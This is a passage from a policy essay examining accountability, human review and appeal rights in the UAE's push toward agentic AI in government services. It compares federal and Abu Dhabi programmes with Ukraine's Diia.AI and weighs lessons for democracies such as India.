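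Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*, published in June, names its experts. Aben Pagar heads digital risk consulting at Konexo, and Nasser Ali Khasawneh leads technology work at the law firm Eversheds Sutherland. Konexo is part of Eversheds Sutherland, so the two are in effect colleagues at a business that sells advice on such rules.

Neither of them opposes the plan. Pagar praises Gulf governments' ambition but says that many of their governance frameworks are "still maturing" in day-to-day operations. He wants every AI system to have a designated owner who is responsible for its performance and risks for as long as it runs. He also thinks people should be able to understand decisions that AI has influenced and, where necessary, challenge them. Khasawneh expects the government to build on rules that vary with risk and to make clearer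 how officials should apply them.

A month earlier, the government had partly answered the question of who is in charge. Under its framework of 18 May, the minister or chief of each federal body heads the team that carries out the project there. The essay's claim is too strong at that level, because anyone can look up who runs a ministry. But the framework, as the Dubai Media Office published it, does not assign each agent an owner, which Pagar recommends, or specify who compensates people for an agent's mistakes. It also makes the same person responsible for converting the body quickly and for finding faults in the conversion.

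Responsibility is harder to assign when agents work across several agencies. Suppose the licensing agent turns down the café because the safety agency's records wrongly list the building as condemned. The licensing ministry can say its agent applied the rules correctly, the safety agency can say it never refused anyone a licence, and the company that built the agent can say the software worked as designed. Each minister heads a team for one ministry, but the mistake involved two. The Week, which was mostly favourable to the UAE's approach, listed this problem among the new risks.

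A think tank's closed-door discussion produced more specific proposals than most press coverage did. According to ORF Middle East's *Roundtable Roundup Agentic AI for Government Services*, participants suggested naming officials to oversee the most autonomous systems, logging every decision that AI contributes to, and having independent bodies certify systems before launch. They also wanted "kill switches" to stop agents that behave unexpectedly, and thought governments should pass the necessary laws before deploying agents at scale. The summary does not name the participants, so their expertise is hard to judge, but a ministry could act on their advice.

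The UAE appears to have adopted the logging. Its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said in October that AI systems and employees can continuously audit the records in the federal "control tower", خليل reported. This partly answers the essay's argument about opacity, in which Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that when an agent takes many decisions in sequence, each building on the last, the causal trail has disappeared by the time anyone sees the harm. Software can preserve that trail by recording every step, which few officials do when they make decisions.

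The log of an agent's steps may not include its reasons. It might show that the agent rejected the applicant's lease, but not why it treated two spellings of her street as different addresses. The auditors Al Olama described all either work for the government or are AI systems. He did not say whether an applicant or a judge could see the log.

Patients may end up better protected than licence applicants. When the Cabinet adopted the May framework, it also approved drafting a federal law on AI in healthcare, which will cover legal liability and patients' rights. The Cabinet's text mentions no equivalent law for the agentic AI project.

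### The OECD's "AI hazard" label

The OECD's incident monitor labels the plan an "AI hazard" and files it under accountability and "democracy & human autonomy". An AI system generated the label and the reasoning behind it, and the OECD does not present either as its own judgement.

The reasoning behind the label is also thin: the plan gives AI systems autonomy on a large scale, so failures or misuse could plausibly lead to mismanagement, violations of rights or disruption. Failures or misuse of most large government computer systems could do the same. The reasoning leaves out how often a person would approve decisions and what someone could do about a bad one. It is based on news reports from 23 April, so it doesn't cover the rules that followed. The label may be useful for sorting news, but it adds nothing to the case against the plan.

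### Would anyone find out?

The Decoder raised a problem that the essay barely touches. It wrote that AI systems that make their own decisions are prone to error and bias, and that few people in the UAE can hold them in check because the country is not a democracy and its press is not fully free. This was the outlet's own view. Its short news item quoted no expert and did not explain how the lack of oversight would matter.

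*AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, published on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, concerns the UAE's earlier plan to use AI in lawmaking, but much of it applies to agents too. It describes the country as a federation of monarchies without direct elections of legislators, and cites its poor ratings for political rights and civil liberties from the US organisation Freedom House. It mainly warns that powerful people will use AI to advance their own interests while it gives their decisions "a patina of objectivity".

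This danger exists even if the AI makes no mistakes. If a rule is unjust, an agent that works perfectly will apply it to everyone, and a refusal from a computer may look more neutral than one from an official. But the same essay points out that people in undemocratic states already live under arbitrary laws. The fair comparison is with the officials who apply those laws now, some of whom may be less consistent than an agent.

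In the Dutch affair and in similar cases in Australia and the United States, outside scrutiny helped to end the harm or put it on record, though it did not prevent it. In the Netherlands, journalists and a few members of parliament spent years extracting documents from the government, a parliamentary committee questioned those responsible, and the cabinet resigned. In Australia, a Royal Commission investigated Robodebt, a scheme that had pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for debts. In the United States, courts halted algorithms that had cut home care for disabled people in Arkansas and Idaho.

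All the scandals in the essay come from democracies, perhaps partly because similar failures elsewhere are less likely to become public. The UAE has a Federal National Council that discusses legislation, but the rulers appoint half of its members and choose who may vote for the rest. Residents also have reason to be careful about complaining in public. During the war, police reportedly arrested dozens of people over footage of the attacks or posts about them. Those arrests had nothing to do with government services, but they might still discourage complaints from foreign workers, whose right to stay depends on the authorities. If no scandal has emerged by 2028, that will be weaker evidence that the agents work well than it would be in the Netherlands.

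The government does promise accountability. In January Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, told an audience at Davos that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). She also promised full human oversight and respect for due process, but she was speaking about lawmaking, and before the April announcement.

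Her principle leaves open whom the responsible humans answer to. In the UAE they answer mainly to their superiors, who can act quickly. A prime minister who hears that an agent is refusing valid applications could have it switched off the same day, whereas the Dutch authorities took years to stop. But he has to hear about the problem first, and a minister under pressure to adopt AI quickly has a reason to hide it.

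### Can a resident appeal to a person?

In August, the National Committee for Agentic AI issued guidance to federal bodies that residents should usually be able to reach a person. The coverage does not identify any law that guarantees human review of an agent's decision.

The guidance is a manual for designing services. According to Al Bayan, an agent should explain the steps to the user and get consent before acting. It should not ask for documents the user has already given to any government body. When necessary, it should pass the case to a specialist employee with the full details, so the user does not have to repeat them. At the end, the user should get a clear result and be able to ask questions, correct mistakes or object. The UAE Government portal adds that the guidance protects privacy and provides for human support "when needed".

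In their essay, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe a single mother whose benefits an AI agent has frozen, and who goes from one automated system to another without finding a human being. If ministries follow the guide, an employee should take over her case and already know what has happened.

How well this works will depend on details missing from the published descriptions. If the agent decides when human support is "needed", it may not offer any to someone it has just refused. Al Bayan lists the right to object separately from the transfer to an employee, so another AI system could handle the objection. It is also unclear how long a review may take, whether the employee can overturn the decision, and whether the decision takes effect during the review. For a worker about to lose legal residency, the last point could matter most.

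The rule on consent also has a gap, because the guide covers services that people ask for. The café owner can agree before an agent submits her application or takes her fee, but no tax authority asks a company's permission before selecting it for an audit. In the worst scandals in the essay, governments pursued people who had not asked for anything. A consent rule would have done little for the Dutch parents, because the authority started the investigations.

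A resident might also struggle to cite the guide because the government has published it only in Arabic. That is understandable for a guide meant for officials, but most of the people the agents will serve come from abroad.

Existing law offers some protection. UAE tax law, for example, lets a taxpayer ask the tax authority to reconsider a decision, then take the dispute to a committee and to court. Such rights presumably still apply when an AI agent has made the decision or helped to make it, but they vary from service to service, and lawmakers wrote them with officials in mind. Contesting a decision can also take months, far longer than an agent may need to make one.

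ORF Middle East's participants wanted people to remain central to decisions about healthcare, immigration, welfare, security screening and court cases, and the think tank's recommendations add taxation. The participants thought agents should start with busy, low-risk services such as licence renewals. Residency renewals belong to both groups, since most are routine but someone wrongly refused can lose their job and home. The government could let agents approve renewals and require an official to sign every refusal. Ranjan recommended a broader framework that sets out which decisions AI may take alone, which need human review and which people must lead. The UAE has not announced such a framework or a rule that officials must sign refusals.

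## Was the UAE first, and how does it compare with other governments?

Most outlets that compared the UAE with other governments did not name the others. Fox News and Punjab Kesari contrasted it with governments that were still talking about AI. In Fortune, Rashid called Western governments "often tech-phobic", and Stanciuc wrote for the technology site The Next Web that most governments were "still drafting their first AI strategy". Both were writing about the emirate of Abu Dhabi, whose programme is separate from the federal one and older.

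Comparisons this vague are hard to check. A more precise one is with Ukraine, whose national government was using an AI agent to issue documents to the public about seven months before Sheikh Mohammed's announcement.

### What Ukraine had already built

Ukrainians deal with their government through an app and website called Diia. By 9 October 2025, they had been using its AI assistant, Diia.AI, for more than three weeks, according to *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. The assistant's first service was an income certificate. According to the OECD's register of AI policies, a user types that she needs one, and it arrives in her account, with an email when it is ready.

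On 14 May 2026 the ministry added the agent to the phone app, offering three services: residence certificates for adults, residence certificates for children, and traffic fines. razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026) reported a million users after seven days. The ministry counted three million in the first month, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026). Diia has 24 million users, according to Internetua's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги* (2026), so about one in eight tried the agent within a month. The agent was still a public test version, and some users may only have been curious.

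These services are simple for the AI to provide. A residence certificate repeats what an official register already records. For a fine, the agent sends the driver a notice and a payment link. Neither task requires the kind of judgement needed for the café licence, such as deciding whether a lease and a safety certificate refer to the same building.

In November, Luukas Ilves, a former AI adviser to Ukraine's digital minister, told RBC-Ukraine that an app called DIAM had cut the time needed to get a building certificate to 15 minutes, according to *Украина входит в топ-5 стран, экспериментирующих с "агентным государством"*. He said this would have been impossible without AI.

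Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation reports that 20 core services account for 70% of requests in Diia. The assistant gives advice on more than 150 services, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. Ukraine could therefore have agents handle well over half of its requests without using them for most services. If demand in the UAE is similarly concentrated, its federal 50% target would be much easier to meet by counting transactions rather than services.

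### Who promised it first, and who delivered it first?

Several governments claim to be first at something in this field, usually with a qualifier such as "national" or "transactional". Ukraine calls Diia.AI the first "national" AI agent to provide services. Its ministry acknowledged that Estonia, Singapore and Britain already had AI assistants but said only Ukraine's provided services directly in the chat, according to UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine*. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2025) launched what it called "the world's first transactional AI public servant" a month after Diia.AI. By then, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, had presented an AI character called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement.

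These claims can coexist because they describe different things. None of them reveals how much of a government's work AI does.

The UAE's federal government was not the first to announce such an ambition. Abu Dhabi launched its strategy for an "AI-native" government in January 2025. Ukraine's digital minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in September 2025 that his country wanted to be the world's first "agentic state". By February, the ministry had written in *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026) that it was already building one.

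The UAE seems to have been the first national government to set a percentage and a deadline for moving to autonomous AI. BeInCrypto and The Deep Dive made this narrower claim in April, and Ukraine's published goals do not contradict it. In *Diia.AI*, Fedorov set a goal for Ukraine to be among the world's top three countries by 2030 in developing AI and using it in the public sector. It could do that without converting any particular share of its services.

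The federal government has a weaker case for having deployed agents first. It launched its first four agents, mostly assistants for officials, on 20 May 2026. Diia.AI had appeared eight months earlier and had reached phones six days earlier.

Abu Dhabi came closer. Its AutoGov feature, which renews licences and pays bills automatically, appeared in October 2025. The emirate's chat assistant had completed more than 1.9 million service cases by January 2026, which would be a lot for three or four months, so it may be older than Diia.AI. But even if Abu Dhabi was ahead of Ukraine, the credit would belong to the emirate, not to the government that made the April announcement.

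### Abu Dhabi's "AI-native" government

If the café were in Abu Dhabi, its owner would deal mostly with TAMM, the emirate's app, which offers more than 1,150 services, including some from private companies. If the streetlight outside broke, she could send a photograph, and AI would route it to the body responsible. TAMM's director general told Axios that the body cannot close a case until the person who reported the problem confirms the repair.

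Once the café is open, AutoGov could renew its trade licence and pay its utility bills. Fast Company Middle East's *Inside Abu Dhabi's race to build an AI-native government* reports that AutoGov already handles both tasks, as well as disability card renewals.

Axios wrote that AutoGov pays what people owe "without being asked", which is slightly misleading. Rashid reported that Ruba Al Hassan, an official at the Department of Government Enablement, described entering her preferences, giving consent and then forgetting about her car registration, so she does ask once. A bank's standing order works in much the same way, and a renewal in which nothing has changed may not need much AI. Noticing a change, such as a lease that has run out, is harder. The department's launch announcement does not explain what AutoGov does when that happens.

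#### The money and the targets

Abu Dhabi is spending 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) on its digital strategy for 2025 to 2027, or about $850 for each of its 4.1 million residents. Its Department of Government Enablement (2026) expects the strategy to add 24 billion dirhams to the economy and create 5,000 jobs. By 2027, the department wants to make every government process digital from start to finish, have more than 200 AI systems in use, and run all government computing in a cloud under the country's control.

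Much of the AI will be for staff. Abu Dhabi is giving Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 35,000 civil servants, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi Expands AI Drive, Deploys Copilot to 35,000 Civil Servants*. The Department of Government Enablement said in a separate announcement about its work with Microsoft that it is aiming for more than 1,000 agents across the public sector, for jobs from processing documents to analysing policy. A February agreement with Inception, part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, covers procurement and human resources.

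None of these targets defines an AI-native government. Officials can still make every decision in a fully digital process. Wesam Lootah, who runs the department's digital arm, told Fast Company Middle East that the goal for 2027 is to build the foundation for a government that anticipates people's needs, and that meeting it does not mean automating everything. That goal is so loose that the emirate could declare success in 2027 almost regardless of what it has built.

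#### Does AI resolve 95% of requests?

One of Abu Dhabi's figures, taken at face value, would mean that the federal government can no longer be first. In January the department reported that TAMM resolves 95% of requests "through AI". Fast Company Middle East later wrote that, according to Lootah, AI resolves more than 95% of service requests "autonomously". This is a much stronger claim, because "through AI" could include a request that AI sorts and an official approves.

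Other official figures support the weaker reading. The director general of TAMM said it resolved 90% of requests within a day. If AI resolves 95%, at least 5% of all requests go through AI and still take longer than a day, perhaps because they are waiting for a missing document or for an official.

The chat assistant's 1.9 million completed cases are also few compared with the 36 million visits to government offices that TAMM is said to prevent each year. If each prevented visit represents one transaction, the assistant's total equals about 5% of one year's transactions. AI elsewhere in the system could be processing many of the others. In September 2025 the Department of Government Enablement described a feature called "predictive decision processing" for routine approvals and compliance checks, but did not say whether an official signs the result.

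Lootah estimates that AI saves people and businesses 54 million hours a year. That is exactly an hour and a half for each prevented visit, so officials probably multiplied the number of prevented visits by an assumed time per visit.

AI may well play some part in most of Abu Dhabi's services, but the published figures do not show that it decides most cases. No other government has shown this either. Ilves said governments have introduced hundreds of agents, but no country has yet achieved the wider transformation he calls an agentic state. He co-founded an initiative that promotes the idea, so he has no obvious reason to play down what governments have achieved. He also thinks trying to be first is mostly marketing.

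Ilves said that every agency in the UAE now uses at least one working agent. If he meant federal agencies, and if he is right, the programme has progressed since September, when ministries had yet to launch the projects they had submitted. One agent in each agency would still fall far short of handling half of the government's work. For now, no government, including the UAE's, can claim to be first at scale.

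### What OpenAI is doing in Abu Dhabi

On 2 November Abu Dhabi signed four agreements involving OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. The most relevant is the "Machine-Readable Government" initiative, which turns some of the emirate's regulations into a form that AI systems can check applications against. The initiative began with food imports, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026). Officials make the final decisions and can trace each AI assessment to the rule behind it.

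Suppose a trader wants to import cheese, and the rules require a health certificate less than 60 days old. The system reads the certificate, finds it is 75 days old, and marks the application as failing that clause. The officer can immediately see the reason, whereas the Dutch officials handling childcare benefits could not see the reasons for their risk scores.

The method works less well for vague rules. If a regulation requires food to be stored "appropriately", someone has to turn that word into a test, such as a maximum temperature, and in doing so decides what the regulation means. An importer who disagrees may need to challenge the test as well as the officer's decision.

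Press reports of the pilot departed from what officials had said, as those in April had. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026) said the AI would "return decisions", although officials had kept the decisions for themselves. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) was more careful than most. It quoted the emirate's ambition to become the first AI-native government and added, "That is a goal. What exists today is a single pilot."

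The headline of Essaid's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026) says processing times will fall from days to minutes. If an officer must approve each case, that is possible only when an officer is free as the application arrives and can read it quickly. Pressure from the emirate to speed up the whole process is therefore likely to make the officer's review less thorough.

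The other agreements cover investment analysis at Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign investor; work for its national oil company; and a five-year plan to bring OpenAI's models to the UAE's government, businesses and schools. OpenAI's partner in all three is Inception42, a G42 subsidiary. Inception42 also plans to install agents across the federal government, according to Circuit's *Abu Dhabi's Inception42 installs AI agents across UAE government*. The emirate and the federal government will therefore share a supplier, and its mistakes could affect both.

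### How the programmes compare

The table covers the federal programme, Abu Dhabi's two projects and Ukraine's agent as they stood in early December 2026. Estonia is left out because, as Ilves noted, it does not yet have an agentic app for government services, despite its reputation as a digital state.

| | UAE federal programme | TAMM and AutoGov (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI pilot (Abu Dhabi) | Diia.AI (Ukraine) |
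|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is live | Agents mostly for officials; Mira, for the public, due in March 2027 | Renewals, bill payments and other services | Checks on food imports | Certificates and traffic fines |
| What AI may do without an official's approval | No published list | Renew licences and pay bills, once the user consents | Assess applications, but not decide them | Issue certificates from official records |
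| Users | No published figure | 3.8 million for the whole app | No published figure | 3 million in the phone app's first month |
| Target | Half of sectors, services and operations by April 2028 | "AI-native" government by 2027 | Same 2027 goal; no schedule for other services | World's top three for AI by 2030 |
| Help or appeal | Users can object; no announced guarantee of human review | Telephone, video and home visits | An official decides and can see the rule | None mentioned at launch |

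The user figures are not equivalent, because Ukraine's covers people who used the agent, while Abu Dhabi's includes people who may have used TAMM only to pay a parking fine. Axios called TAMM's adoption "near-universal", which fits 3.8 million users in an emirate of 4.1 million people. But that population includes small children, and visitors can also use the app, so some users probably live elsewhere.

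Lootah told Fast Company Middle East that Abu Dhabi always has a "human in the loop", and gave telephone support, video support and home visits as examples. These are useful forms of customer service, especially for people who struggle with apps, but they don't involve a person approving the AI's decisions. Requiring an officer to approve every renewal would make AutoGov much less automatic.

### Could a democracy copy it?

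After describing TAMM admiringly, Axios offered what it called a "reality check". It wrote that the UAE's royal family controls both government and business, which allows changes that "couldn't be replicated in a democracy". But the same article describes many ministers from other governments who visit Abu Dhabi and want to replicate TAMM.

Stanciuc made that aside the main argument of her July article and went further than Axios, writing that the system works only because an absolute monarchy can rebuild the state in a way no democracy could. She relied on Axios's interviews with the head of TAMM, so the two articles are not independent evidence.

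Ukraine is a good reason to doubt this. It is a democracy, although it has not held national elections under martial law, and millions of Ukrainians have used its government's AI agent. A government does not need Abu Dhabi's wealth either. Ukraine built the phone version on Google's Gemini model with British and Swiss aid, according to its Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). The war may have helped. EconoTimes reported that Ukraine's chief AI officer told Euronews that pressure to keep services running had sped up adoption.

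The UAE's federal government has much the same political system as Abu Dhabi and the same leader, but it launched its first agents seven months after Abu Dhabi's AutoGov, so an absolute monarchy evidently doesn't produce an AI-run government by itself. Abu Dhabi had spent years bringing its services together in one app. It had also put a chief digital and AI officer in every government body, which a democratic prime minister could do too.

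Stanciuc's argument is more convincing on cooperation between departments. Al Hassan said delegations from Europe and South Asia often ask how Abu Dhabi got everyone to work together. She described meetings where eight government groups agree on the shared goal before discussion begins, and said, "There is no more fighting." Rashid's explanation includes money and the authority to require departments to take part.

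Health records are one example of that authority. Licensed clinics and hospitals in Abu Dhabi must join a shared records system called Malaffi unless they are exempt, and those that refuse can be denied licence renewal. By August 2025, Malaffi held 3.5 billion records from more than 3,000 facilities. The rules let doctors share records through it without a patient's written consent, and Rashid found it unclear what permission the government needs before AI analyses the records. A democracy could pass a similar law, but patients and doctors would have more chances to change or block it.

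The state is also closer to its suppliers than most democracies would accept. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser, according to Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. These ties make it easier for the government and G42 to agree on a project, but harder for an official to tell G42 that its product is not good enough.

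Public trust may help as well. Rashid cites a survey by the consultancy Edelman in which 86% of people in the UAE trusted their government to do the right thing, compared with 53% across 28 other countries. Some people in the UAE may hesitate to tell a pollster that they distrust the government, so the true gap could be smaller. Zhang (2024) argued that consumers in authoritarian countries tend to be more supportive of AI, and that companies building it face more lenient rules there.

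Democracies can copy the app and the agents, then, though probably not the speed.

### What The Week wanted for India

The Week, an Indian magazine, asked which parts of the UAE's approach would be safe for India to copy. It described the UAE as a centralised, high-income federation and India as a democracy of more than 1.4 billion people, with power spread across national, state and local governments. India would need to spend about $1.2 trillion to match Abu Dhabi's spending per resident, although the cost of software per person falls sharply as more people use it.

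India already has much of the groundwork for using AI agents in government. Aadhaar identifies people by their fingerprints and irises, UPI moves payments between banks, and DigiLocker stores official documents. The Week suggested that agents could use such systems to handle a welfare claim, a licence renewal or a complaint across several departments, so that people would not have to visit each department's website.

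It expressed more concern about welfare. Digital systems already play a large part in deciding who gets help in India, and a failed identity check can have serious consequences. An agent that automatically cancelled benefits or denied pensions could spread such errors much further. A café owner whose licence is a month late loses rent but can probably still buy food. Someone who depends on a pension for food may not be able to, so even a mistake that officials correct within a month does real harm.

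The Week proposed letting agents find cases, gather the evidence and recommend what to do, while people review the consequential decisions. This would reduce the savings, but perhaps not by much. If an agent checked 100 million pensions a year and recommended stopping 1% of them, officials would have a million cases to review. If each official reviewed 20 cases a day for 250 days a year, 200 officials could review them all, spending about 24 minutes on each.
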